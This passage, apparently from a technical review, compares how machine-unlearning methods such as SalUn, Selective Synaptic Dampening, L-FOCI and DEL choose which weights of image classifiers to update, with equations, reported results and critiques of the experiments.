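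SRAGU beats AGU in every row of the table, but the inconsistencies make the size of its advantage unreliable. It is also unclear whether the advantage depends on the eigenvalues. In the ResNet-18, the exponent rises steadily with depth, from 1.70 in the first layer to 4.80 at the end. SRAGU therefore shifts updates from both ends of the network to the middle. The first layer's share of the total change falls from 12% under AGU to 5%, while the share of a block in the middle rises from 11% to 16%. Partohaghighi and colleagues found a similar pattern with depth in other networks, but they didn't compare SRAGU with a fixed weighting that favours the middle layers.

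## Scoring single weights by gradient and Fisher information

Rules that score single weights start from the forget set, unlike the ranking of layers by average sharpness. They score each weight by how strongly the loss on the forget set depends on it, then select the highest-scoring weights for updating, whichever layers they are in.

### SalUn

SalUn scores each weight by its saliency, computed with the forget set's original labels. Fan and colleagues set the threshold at the median, so half the weights may move, or about 5.6 million in a ResNet-18. The update trains them on the forget set with random wrong labels $y'$ and on the retain set with its true labels:

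$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\ell(\theta;x,y')+c\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much the retain set counts. The retain set therefore limits damage during the update but does not affect which weights are selected.

The median was a convenient default, and the best share of weights to update fell as the forget set grew. Fan and colleagues also tried replacing the mask with a penalty on the total distance the weights move, but it did no better than the mask.

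They reported these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen images as the forget set. The last column gives the share of forgotten images that a membership inference attack classifies as unseen.

| Share forgotten | Network | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy, training data | Held-out accuracy | Taken for unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained reference | 94.76% | 100.00% | 94.26% | 12.88% |
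| 10% | Random labels, all weights | 92.39% | 99.67% | 92.83% | 37.36% |
| 10% | SalUn | 97.15% | 99.62% | 93.93% | 14.39% |
| 50% | Retrained reference | 92.09% | 100.00% | 91.72% | 19.29% |
| 50% | Random labels, all weights | 95.20% | 99.55% | 91.31% | 41.95% |
| 50% | SalUn | 92.25% | 94.28% | 89.29% | 16.99% |

The 0.2% gap to retraining reported in the abstract matches only the forget accuracy in the 50% test. With 10% forgotten, SalUn's main advantage over plain random labels is in the membership test. With 50% forgotten, the masked version's retained accuracy is more than five points lower than the unmasked version's, although masks are usually used to protect retained accuracy. Fan and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so these rows differ in more than the mask. Later tests that change only the mask further limit the case for saliency.

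### Selective Synaptic Dampening

SalUn opens a weight with a large forget-set gradient even if the retain set depends on the same weight. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, try to avoid this by comparing two Fisher diagonals. Let $F_i(D_f)$ be the average squared gradient at weight $i$ on the forget set and $F_i(D)$ the same average on the full training data. The method selects a weight if

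$$F_i(D_f)>\alpha\,F_i(D)$$

and multiplies each selected weight by

$$\beta_i=\min\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\,1\right)$$

There is no further training. Foster and colleagues use the full data instead of the retain set so that the developer can compute $F_i(D)$ once, store it and discard the pictures. For a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets they set $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$. Three weights show what happens:

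| Weight | Fisher, full data | Fisher, forget set | Ratio | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 | −1.5 (unchanged) |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.6 × 0.025 = 0.015 |

The weight of −1.5 is the most important one for the forget set, so a score based only on the forget set would rank it first. Dampening does not change it because it is also important for the rest of the training data.

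With these settings, every selected weight loses more than nine tenths of its value, since its ratio exceeds 10 and $\beta_i$ is one divided by the ratio. Retraining without the bad examples would often change the weight much less. Suppose a weight is 0.6 after training with the bad examples and would have been 0.5 without them. Multiplying it by $\beta_i = 0.08$ reduces it to 0.048.

An influence update uses the same ingredients differently. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares dampening with this one-step deletion of a single record $i$ out of $n$:

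$$\theta'=\theta+\frac{g_i-\bar g}{(n-1)(I+0.01)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the record's gradient, $\bar g$ is the average gradient and $I$ is the Fisher diagonal on all the data. Both methods divide by $I$, which protects weights that many examples depend on. But the influence update keeps the sign of the gradient and moves the weight in the direction that raises the record's loss, whereas dampening moves it towards zero whether or not that makes the network forget.

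#### A limit on the ratio

The forget set is part of the full data, which puts a ceiling on the ratio. If it has $m$ of the $N$ examples, it contributes at least $\frac{m}{N}F_i(D_f)$ to the full average, so

$$\frac{F_i(D_f)}{F_i(D)}\le\frac{N}{m}$$

When the forget set is one class of CIFAR-100, which is 1% of the data, the ceiling is 100, so a threshold of 10 selects weights where the forget set supplies more than a tenth of the total squared gradient. For 2,500 wrong labels among 50,000, the ceiling is 20, and the forget set must supply more than half of the total for a weight to be selected. For a whole class of CIFAR-10, the ceiling equals the threshold of 10, so the rule as written selects no weights.

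The original code doesn't follow the formula, though. It averages the gradients within each batch before squaring them, as Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*. If the gradients at a weight have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the correct score is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$, while random batches of size $B$ give about $\mu^2+\sigma^2/B$. The mean therefore counts for much more relative to the variance. For example, if the variance is 1 on both sets and the mean is 0 on the full data and 0.5 on the forget set, the correct ratio is 1.25, far below the threshold. With batches of 64, the code gives 17 and selects the weight.

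Lanyon and colleagues corrected the code but kept the threshold at 10. In tests of forgetting whole classes, the standard deviation of forget accuracy across training runs rose from about 0.3 points to 21. A threshold tuned for the inflated ratios was probably too high for the correct ones in some networks.

#### Results and variants

The headline test removed the class "rocket" from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Retained accuracy fell from 76.27% to 74.54%, compared with 72.83% for the retrained reference, and accuracy on rockets fell to zero. Dampening changed only 1.7% of the weights and took 120 seconds, while retraining took 1,805. (These accuracies appear to be on held-out pictures, which is how Lanyon and colleagues measure them with code built on the original.)

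Rocket was also one of the two classes on which Foster and colleagues tuned their settings. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, report that the same settings cut retained accuracy from 76.38% to 44.05% when the class is "baby". Results also depend on the starting network. Over 75 training runs per dataset, Lanyon and colleagues found that retained accuracy after dampening with the original code had a standard deviation of about 11 points, against 0.2 for random labels, so a result from one trained network is weak evidence of how dampening will affect another.

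Schoepf and colleagues' remedy is to fix the share of weights selected instead of the ratio. The share, in percent, is

$$\log\left(1+100\,\frac{m}{N}\right)$$

With a natural logarithm, that is 0.7% of the weights when 1% of the data is bad and 1.8% when 5% is bad. According to the text, the selected weights are those with the highest ratios, although the printed formula for the threshold inverts the ratio. On "baby", retained accuracy is now 76.10%.

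A fixed share also has a drawback, because the method changes that many weights even when the network has little to forget. In CIFAR-20, which merges the 100 classes into 20 broad ones, a network retrained without pictures of the sea still puts 91.47% of them in the right broad class. That accuracy was 75.35% with the fixed ratio and 34.20% with the fixed share.

*FiCABU* (2025), a processor design for unlearning on small devices, varies the threshold and strength of dampening with layer depth. It edits later layers more heavily, on the grounds that they hold class-specific features. It retained more accuracy than plain dampening in every test.

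*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) avoids the need for labels by replacing the Fisher diagonal with the gradient of the length of the network's output. This helps when labels are missing, but limits the method's use for repairing the effects of wrong labels. An image of a cat gives each weight the same score whether it is labelled "cat" or "dog", so the score doesn't identify which weights hold the error.

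### L-FOCI and L-CODEC

In *Deep Unlearning via Randomized Conditionally Independent Hessians*, Mehta, Pal and colleagues (2022) instead choose weights to make a Newton step computationally feasible. Inverting a Hessian takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so selecting 5,000 of a ResNet-18's 11 million weights makes the inversion about ten billion times faster.

Their method works on one example at a time:

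1. Add random noise to the picture many times, run every noisy copy through the network, and record its loss and the output of each neuron or filter.
2. Build up a set of neurons, each time adding the one whose output explains most of the remaining variation in the loss. Stop when the others add nothing.
3. Open the weights that feed the chosen neurons and freeze the rest.

L-FOCI is the search in step 2. It uses L-CODEC to measure dependence, meaning how much one quantity reveals about another once a third is known. L-CODEC estimates this from nearest neighbours in the recorded data, with a little noise added because exact ties slow the neighbour search.

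Mehta and colleagues then apply a Newton step to the selected weights, using only the part of the remaining data's Hessian for those weights. This avoids the mistake of computing a full update and then masking it. They also add noise to the result for privacy.

The weights are selected using only the deleted example, and the retained data enter through the Hessian when those weights are updated. On MNIST, with a model small enough for the comparison, deletion raised the gradient on the deleted example more when it used the selected weights than when it used the same number of random ones. Mehta and colleagues take this as evidence that the selected weights matter more to that example.

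However, conditional independence may be the wrong test for removal. If two neurons always give the same output, the search keeps only one because the other adds no information. That works for predicting the loss, but the second neuron's weights may hold the same memorised detail and stay frozen. SalUn would usually update the weights of both neurons.

The method also needs gradients stored during the last two passes of the original training, so a developer must plan for it in advance. On a face-recognition network with a layer of 25,088 by 4,096 weights, the Hessian for even a few neurons didn't fit in memory, so Mehta and colleagues had to limit each deletion to one neuron. A deletion from a ResNet-50 with 24 million weights took about three minutes. At that rate, removing 2,500 wrong labels would take more than five days.

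### What the scores measure

Two weights with four forget-set gradients each show how saliency and the Fisher diagonal can disagree:

| | Gradients | Size of the mean | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight B | 3, −3, 1, −1 | 0 | 5 |

Saliency ranks A first and the Fisher diagonal ranks B first. Changing A slightly moves the loss on all four examples in the same direction, so A is the better weight for changing the forget loss as a whole. Changing B makes the network forget some examples but fit others more closely. Wrong labels that follow a pattern, such as many cats labelled "dog", should produce weights like A.

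Curvature measures something else, the cost of moving a weight. The best-step gain $g^2/(2h)$ combined this cost with the forget-set gradient, and the dampening ratio is closely related to it. If all $m$ forget-set gradients agree at a weight, $g^2$ is $m^2F_i(D_f)$. The curvature $h$ of the summed loss is roughly $N F_i(D)$, so

$$\frac{g^2}{2h}\approx\frac{m^2}{2N}\cdot\frac{F_i(D_f)}{F_i(D)}$$

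Dampening then ranks the weights in the same order as the influence update would. When the gradients cancel, as they do at B, the ratio can be high even though the best step gains nothing.

The ratio also has an advantage over saliency in networks where one layer's weights can be scaled up and another's scaled down without changing any prediction. Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 in this way divides its gradients by 10, which can push the whole layer below SalUn's threshold. Both Fisher diagonals for that layer fall by a factor of 100, so their ratio stays the same.

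In practice, saliency and a plain Fisher score often pick the same weights. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* compared masks that allow updates to the top-scoring half of a ResNet-18's weights under each score. Of the weights selected by at least one mask, 83% to 94% were selected by both, compared with 33% expected for two random masks of that size. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared forget-set gradient lies in the last layers before masking. Differences this large between layers can outweigh differences between weights like A and B. The saliency masks for different forgotten classes also overlapped heavily, so much of the selection isn't specific to the forgotten class.

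### Examples the network fits perfectly

All these scores run into trouble when the network has memorised the bad examples. The gradient of the usual classification loss at a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_k\left(p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]\right)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\theta_i}$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $z_k$ its score. As the probability of the given label approaches 1, every bracket approaches zero, and so does the gradient at every weight. An example can thus have shaped the network a great deal and leave almost no gradient behind.

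With two classes and $p$ for the probability of the given label, the example's contribution shrinks by these factors:

| Probability of the label | Gradient, $1-p$ | Squared gradient, $(1-p)^2$ | Curvature, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 |

As the network fits an example better, the squared gradient shrinks faster than the gradient itself, so a Fisher diagonal computed from the given labels depends mostly on the examples that the network fits worst. Suppose the network gives 2,490 mislabelled pictures their wrong labels with a probability of 0.999 and another ten with a probability of 0.5. If the pictures are otherwise alike, those ten supply 99.9% of the Fisher score, but only about two thirds of the mean gradient if all the gradients agree. The choice of which weights to change would then depend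 largely on the ten pictures that the network memorised least.

SalUn's median threshold selects half the weights for updating no matter how small the gradients are. When they are very small, the ranking may reflect a few odd examples or rounding noise. Dampening compares each weight's Fisher information on the forget set with its Fisher information on the training data as a whole, so it depends on how well the network fits the forget set relative to the rest. If the network gives the labels of pictures in the forget set a probability of 0.999 and those of typical pictures 0.99, the ratio falls by a factor of 100 and the method may select no weights. Wrong labels that the network fits less well than right ones would raise the ratio.

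When the right labels are known, a developer can avoid this problem by computing the score with them. An image of a cat that the network confidently classifies as a dog has almost no gradient under the label "dog", but under the label "cat" the bracket for the cat score is close to −1. Fan and colleagues allow other forget losses in the mask, but they use the original labels. They therefore compute the mask from gradients that may be close to zero, while the update that follows uses the large gradients from random labels, which may be strongest at other weights.

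### Scores that protect the retain set

*Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* tests whether choosing weights from the forget set alone harms similar retained pictures, and whether a better score can prevent it. Its basic score for a weight is

$$s_i=|\theta_i\,g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient on a chosen set of examples. Multiplying by the weight removes the dependence on layer scale. The method averages the highest scores in each channel and selects channels until they contain 30% of the network's weights. It then resets those weights to random values and fine-tunes them on the retain set.

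The baseline, which follows the DEL rule of Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, uses only the forget-set score $s^f$. The proposed alternatives also use a retain-set score $s^r$:

$$\text{difference: }\max(s^f_i-s^r_i,\,0)\qquad\text{ratio: }\frac{s^f_i}{s^r_i+10^{-8}}$$

The experiment removed 5,000 randomly chosen pictures from a ResNet-18 trained on 40,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. To measure damage to similar pictures, the researchers used the original network's features to find the nearest retained picture of the same class for each forgotten one, which gave 4,575 distinct pictures. The two retain-aware scores below used a random sample of 5,000 retained pictures.

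| Network | Held-out accuracy | Forget accuracy | Retained accuracy, all training pictures | Retained accuracy, similar training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 85.91% | 86.32% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Forget set only | 83.33% | 83.62% | 99.51% | 99.69% |
| Difference | 85.27% | 85.76% | 99.89% | 99.96% |
| Ratio | 87.07% | 90.18% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

The difference score cuts errors on similar pictures from about 14 to two. But the baseline damaged similar pictures less than retained pictures overall, so the result doesn't show that similar pictures are especially at risk. The researchers suggest that these pictures have many close neighbours in the training data and are easy to relearn during fine-tuning. *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, by contrast, reports harm concentrated on similar examples.

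The 1.9-point gain in held-out accuracy is larger, about 190 of the 10,000 test pictures, but the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. It also tested a weighted difference, $w\,s^f_i-s^r_i$, with $w$ set to 3, 5 or 7. Four of those six variants hurt performance on similar pictures more than the baseline did.

Choosing weights by the ratio score keeps the most accuracy because the network forgets too little. The resulting network is 3.1 points more accurate on the forgotten pictures than on held-out ones, compared with 0.4 points for the retrained reference. A ratio can be high for weights that hardly matter to either set. In the dampening example, the weight with the highest ratio, 40, had the smallest Fisher value on the forget set. Subtracting the two Fisher values would rank the weight whose value is −1.5 first.

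The reference network may be a weak standard here. It trained for 35 rounds, compared with 50 for the original network, and its held-out accuracy is four points lower than the original's 89.87%. That is a large drop for removing an eighth of the data. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy after retraining without half the data was only 2.5 points lower than after retraining without a tenth. A method that matches this reference may have lost accuracy that proper retraining would have kept.

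There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that mean gradients can protect the retain set. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the summed gradients of the forget and retain sets cancel at every weight. With 5,000 forgotten and 35,000 retained pictures, the mean retain-set gradient is therefore a seventh the size of the mean forget-set gradient, with the opposite sign. The difference score becomes $\frac{6}{7}s^f_i$ and ranks the weights just as the baseline does. The ratio is 7 for every weight, so it cannot rank them.

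In practice, training stops before reaching a minimum, and the penalty on large weights also keeps the gradients from cancelling exactly. Using a random sample of the retain set makes the cancellation even less exact, which may be why the difference score worked better with 5,000 retained pictures than with all 35,000. Squared gradients can't cancel, so a difference of Fisher diagonals would still separate the two sets at the minimum, unless the network fits every example perfectly.

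## Head-to-head tests of selection rules in image classifiers

A few studies compare selection rules by keeping the update fixed and changing only which weights are selected, and their results conflict. The choice of rule changes accuracy by several percentage points in tests that delete individual examples by resetting weights. But random weights do as well as selected ones in a test that deletes whole classes by gradient steps.

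### Deletion by Example Localization

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues compared several selection rules while developing their method, Deletion by Example Localization (DEL). DEL's rule, which was the baseline in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, scores each weight by $|\theta_i\,g_i|$ on the forget set and each channel by the average of its $h$ highest weight scores. It then selects the top-scoring channels up to a set share of the network's weights. DEL resets those channels and fine-tunes them, along with the last layer, on the retain set.

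When $h$ is 2, a channel P with weight scores of 0.10, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 has a channel score of 0.09, and a channel Q with weight scores of 0.12, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 has a channel score of 0.07. DEL selects P before Q, although Q contains the highest-scoring weight.

Multiplying the gradient by the weight makes DEL's score suit its update, which resets the selected weights. Setting a weight to zero changes the forget loss by roughly $-\theta_i g_i$, so DEL's score estimates how much removing the weight would affect that loss. SalUn's score, the gradient alone, estimates the effect of a small change of fixed size. SalUn ranks a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 above a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2, but DEL reverses the order (0.02 against 0.10). DEL's estimate is rough because a reset is a large change and the new values are random instead of zero.

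### Eight combinations of score and granularity

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested four selection scores on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and applied each to individual weights and to whole channels. Every combination selected 15% of the weights and was followed by the same reset and fine-tuning. One forget set contained half of the bird pictures and half of the dog pictures, and the other was a random 10% of the training data.

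The table gives differences from the retrained reference in percentage points. A positive number under "forget" means the network still recognises too many forgotten pictures, and a negative number means it recognises too few.

| Unit | Score | Birds and dogs: forget | Birds and dogs: held-out | Random: forget | Random: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Forget-set gradient (SalUn) | +7.58 | −3.63 | +6.72 | −1.98 |
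| Weight | Size of the weight | −15.50 | −10.80 | −11.67 | −11.11 |
| Weight | Weight × gradient, all training data | −14.03 | −10.60 | −11.19 | −10.90 |
| Weight | Weight × gradient, forget set | −15.07 | −11.55 | −11.15 | −11.05 |
| Channel | Forget-set gradient | +12.33 | −1.55 | +5.18 | −1.26 |
| Channel | Size of the weight | −6.02 | −5.64 | −1.33 | −2.86 |
| Channel | Weight × gradient, all training data | +2.52 | −3.52 | −1.69 | −2.27 |
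| Channel | Weight × gradient, forget set (DEL) | −1.58 | −4.41 | −0.65 | −3.05 |

DEL comes closest to the reference's forget accuracy on both forget sets, while SalUn's rule leaves it about seven points too high. But combinations that lower forget accuracy more also tend to lower held-out accuracy more. On birds and dogs, held-out accuracy fell by 1.55 to 3.63 points for the combinations with the least forgetting and by 10.60 to 11.55 points for those with the most. Damage to the network lowers both accuracies, so much of the difference between rules may come from how much damage each does at a given budget. SalUn's rule with more weights, or the single-weight version of DEL's score with fewer, might give the same results as DEL.

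Tests at other budgets partly address this objection. DEL stayed near the reference over a wider range of budgets than any other rule, so it is easier to use even if another rule could match it at one well-chosen budget.

When the forget set is a random sample, it hardly matters for choosing which channels to update. Ranking channels by weight size, which doesn't use the forget set, came within 1.33 points of the reference's forget accuracy and lost slightly less held-out accuracy than DEL. On birds and dogs, ranking by weight size worked less well, but ranking by gradients from the whole training set still did nearly as well as DEL on forgetting and preserved 0.9 points more held-out accuracy.

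Gaps this small are hard to interpret. In the experiments above, with 15% of the weights, DEL forgot slightly too much on both forget sets, but in a separate experiment with 16%, it left forget accuracy 2.86 points too high.

### Random masks with the same number of weights in each layer

That separate experiment replaced each selected mask with a random one that allowed updates to the same number of weights or channels in each layer. It also included CritMem, a slower rule that processes the forget set one image at a time. CritMem resets the channel with the highest weight-times-gradient score, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the network misclassifies the image. Its mask contains every channel reset for any image.

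The differences from the retrained reference were as follows:

| Rule | Forget: selected | Forget: random | Held-out: selected | Held-out: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritMem (channels) | +13.25 | +18.60 | −2.85 | −1.99 |
| SalUn's rule (single weights) | +8.26 | +13.26 | −3.50 | −1.91 |
| DEL (channels) | +2.86 | +8.58 | −2.62 | −1.89 |

In all three cases, selection brought forget accuracy five to six points closer to the reference. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues conclude that localised unlearning succeeds because it finds the critical weights. But the random masks preserved more held-out accuracy, so the gain from selection could again come from greater damage to the network. Resetting important weights disrupts a network more than resetting random ones, and a larger random mask might have produced just as much forgetting.

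The random masks also provide a rare measurement of how much the choice of layers matters. Updating random channels left forget accuracy 8.58 points too high when the number of channels in each layer matched DEL's, and 18.60 points too high when it matched CritMem's. Both masks allowed updates to 16% of the weights, in whole channels, so they differed mainly in how they spread those channels over the layers. The ten-point gap is nearly twice the effect of picking the right channels within each layer. Updating random channels in DEL's proportions produced about as much forgetting as updating the weights that SalUn's rule selected, and it reduced held-out accuracy less (1.89 points against 3.50).

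Choosing whole layers by position worked less well. With small budgets, resetting the last layers preserved held-out accuracy but left forget accuracy far too high. Resetting the first layers lowered forget accuracy much more, perhaps because every later layer depends on them, but held-out accuracy was poor at several budgets.

### DEL against retraining

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and a ResNet-50 on 100 classes of ImageNet. In these tests, DEL, SalUn's rule and the first-layers rule all reset 30% of the weights and then fine-tuned them, so the comparison is fairly clean. (The researchers tuned the settings separately for each rule.) The numbers are again differences from the retrained reference:

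| Dataset and forget set | Rule | Forget | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, half of two classes | First layers | −5.20 | −3.78 |
| | SalUn's rule | −1.71 | −2.55 |
| | DEL | −0.75 | −0.78 |
| SVHN, random | First layers | −3.09 | −3.56 |
| | SalUn's rule | −0.78 | −3.68 |
| | DEL | −0.46 | −0.89 |
| ImageNet-100, random | First layers | +1.69 | −11.72 |
| | SalUn's rule | −1.36 | −6.09 |
| | DEL | −0.78 | −5.20 |

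The SVHN results are the best evidence that a selection rule can protect retained accuracy. DEL matches the reference's forget accuracy at least as well as SalUn's rule does and loses 1.8 to 2.8 points less on held-out data, which damage alone can't explain. On ImageNet-100, held-out accuracy differs by only 0.9 points, and each figure has a margin of about one point.

On CIFAR-10, DEL's held-out accuracy was 2.23 points below the reference for birds and dogs and 1.87 points below for the random forget set. A method that fine-tunes all the weights with a penalty on their total size was 2.07 and 0.62 points below. Its forget accuracy differed from the reference by 1.50 and 1.80 points, compared with 0.43 and 0.97 for DEL. Restricting the update therefore did not improve held-out accuracy here, but it brought forget accuracy slightly closer to the reference. On ImageNet-100, the penalty method's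 held-out accuracy was 4.1 points higher than DEL's, but its forget accuracy was 5.58 points too high.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of selection rule changed retained accuracy on the training data by less than one percentage point, while the choice of update method changed it by about seven. Retained accuracy was between 99.97% and 100% for every rule after reset and fine-tuning, and between 92.23% and 93.16% with random labels.

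DEL had a much larger lead on CIFAR-10 under a membership inference attack that uses the network's confidence. The share of forgotten pictures that the attack classified as unseen differed from the reference by less than one point after DEL, but by 14 to 24 points after SalUn. Most of that gap probably comes from SalUn's random labels, because random labels without any mask led to differences of 20 to 32 points. On SVHN, where both rules used resets, the differences were nearly equal for the two-class forget set (1.12 points for DEL and 1.67 for SalUn's rule), but DEL was clearly better for the random forget set (5.48 against 17.77).

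The reference network may be too easy to match. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues trained it for 20 rounds at half the original learning rate, compared with 50 rounds for the original CIFAR-10 network. Fine-tuning the original network on the retain set gave held-out accuracy 1.6 to 2.0 points higher than the reference. These numbers come from the 2024 preprint, which describes DEL as a new state of the art. The abstract of the version published in 2025 claims only better trade-offs between unlearning and accuracy.

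### The same gradient steps with different masks

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* tests masks on a different task, deleting a whole class. For each of ten classes in CIFAR-10 and ten in CIFAR-100, the researchers started from a trained ResNet-18 and ran ten rounds of SalUn-style training on wrong labels. They kept the objective, learning rate and data the same and varied only the mask, which allowed updates to the half of the weights with the highest saliency, the half with the highest Fisher diagonal values, a random half, or all the weights. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

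Their main measure is a few-shot attack on the features. The attacker averages the features of five pictures from the forgotten class, then assigns each held-out picture of that class to the nearest class average. The table gives the share that the attack recognises:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask (SalUn) | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
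| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, all four updates leave the class about 52 points easier to recover than retraining does, and the mask makes no visible difference. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence by itself, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test. It ruled out an average gap of more than five points for every pair of masks on CIFAR-10.

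On CIFAR-100, the few-shot attack's results varied too much between classes to compare the selection rules. A linear probe gave steadier results, which differed by at most 0.6 points between the saliency, random and unmasked updates. The probe also gives a smaller estimate of how much information about the forgotten class remains after unlearning. On CIFAR-10, it recognises that class 98.0% of the time after SalUn and 91.8% after retraining, a gap of about six points, compared with 52 for the few-shot attack.

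The paper doesn't report retained accuracy for each of these masks, which is a serious omission because masks are usually used to protect it. The experiment is good evidence that saliency doesn't help erase a class from the features, but it doesn't rule out that saliency helps preserve the other classes.

#### Why the masks might be equivalent

The researchers attribute the result to the forget-set gradient being concentrated in the late layers (the last two of the network's four stages and the last layer), which would make every mask change mostly the same part of the network. Consistent with this, the features change little in the first three stages and substantially in the fourth, whichever mask the update uses. The saliency and Fisher masks also overlap by 83% to 94%, which helps explain why those two give the same result.

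But those late layers also contain about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights. A gradient spread evenly over all the weights would have 94% of its squared norm there, slightly more than the 92% measured on CIFAR-10. The saliency mask selects a larger share of the weights in the early layers, with 67% in the first stage and 48% in the fourth. A random mask falls mostly in the late layers because most of the weights are there. On CIFAR-10, the gradient used for the update, which is computed with the wrong labels, is more concentrated, with 99% of its squared norm in the late layers.

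The length of the training may be a simpler explanation. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by about

$$\eta\sum_i m_i\,g_i^2$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for an open weight and $g_i$ is its gradient under the wrong labels. A random half of the weights carries about half of the total, so the update makes progress about half as fast as with no mask. The saliency-type masks typically needed one of the ten rounds to converge on CIFAR-100, which leaves plenty of time for an update at half the speed to catch up. A good mask might still matter if the developer could afford only a few steps.

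On CIFAR-10, the paper's masks for two different classes share about 57% of their weights, not much more than the 50% that random masks would share, although the paper describes them as highly overlapping. Masks computed from the same pictures with original and random labels share about 81%. The saliency mask therefore depends a good deal on which pictures produced it, even though this made no difference to the result.

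The code probably gave each forgotten picture the next label on the dataset's numbered list of classes, instead of a random wrong label. After unlearning, the networks classified most aeroplanes as cars, most cars as birds, most birds as cats, and so on down the list, until trucks became aeroplanes. The researchers attribute this pattern to the geometry of the features, but random labels would be very unlikely to produce it. The comparison between masks is still fair because they all had the same labels, but the result may not carry over to truly random labels.

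#### Freezing the late layers

To test their explanation, the researchers froze the fourth stage and the last layer and trained only the earlier stages, which contain 24.8% of the weights. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, which suggests that forgetting doesn't require changes in the late layers.

| Network | Few-shot attack, CIFAR-10 | Few-shot attack, CIFAR-100 | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 |
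|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers only | 92.1% | 59.0% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Early layers only, triple learning rate | 90.4% | 59.4% | 96.4% | 91.2% |
| SalUn | 93.2% | 25.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 25.5% | 91.8% | 87.4% |

Retained accuracy, presumably measured on held-out pictures, stayed at the level of the retrained reference, which was 72% to 74% on CIFAR-100. Tripling the learning rate lowered retained accuracy on CIFAR-100 by three to six points. Forgetting took longer with the late layers frozen, typically two or three rounds on CIFAR-100 instead of one.

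The choice of layers did affect the few-shot attack on CIFAR-100, which recognised 59.0% of the forgotten pictures after training only the early layers, compared with 25.5% after SalUn and 67.9% in the original network. Yet the linear probe found nearly the same amount of information in the early-layer and SalUn networks. Changing the late layers seems to move the forgotten pictures away from their old class average without making them harder to separate from other classes. By the few-shot attack alone, SalUn would appear to match retraining on CIFAR-100, but the probe still shows a five-point gap between them.

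### Resetting the weights with the smallest gradients

SalUn and DEL both select weights that matter to the forget set, but some successful methods do nearly the opposite. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 complete methods, including SalUn, EU-k, CF-k and seven leading entries from a 2023 unlearning competition. The study used five image datasets and two networks, a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, and deleted a random 10% of the training data. It tuned each method over 300 trials, then tested it on ten differently initialised networks.

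Two of the competition entries, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, were the most consistent in accuracy and speed. They also resisted a strong membership inference attack that examines each image separately. Fine-tuning all the weights on the retain set was also a reliable baseline with well-chosen settings.

Masked Small Gradients adds up gradients that would lower the loss on the retain set and raise it on the forget set. It resets the weights where the total is smallest and slows down the training of the others. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the summed gradients $G_r$ and $G_f$ of the retain and forget sets cancel, so the total is

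$$G_r-G_f=-2\,G_f$$

The weights with the smallest forget-set gradients then have the smallest totals, and SalUn would freeze those weights. Real training stops short of an exact minimum, so the two rules won't be perfect opposites.

Convolution Transpose doesn't use data to select weights. It transposes the weights in the convolutional layers, swapping their rows and columns, and then trains the network on the retain set. Transposing keeps the original values but puts them in the wrong places, so the network has to relearn how to use them. The method's success suggests that heavily disrupting a network and then repairing it well can work without any attempt to locate the forgotten data. But each method in the benchmark also has its own way of updating weights, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of which weights are selected.

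*Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. In federated learning, several clients train a shared network, each on its own data, and send only weight updates to a central server. Wei and colleagues split CIFAR-10 evenly among ten clients, then removed one. Their rule resets the weights with the smallest gradients on the remaining clients' data, on the theory that these spare weights hold details that only the departing client supplied. The rule doesn't need the forget set, which may be unavailable once the client has left.

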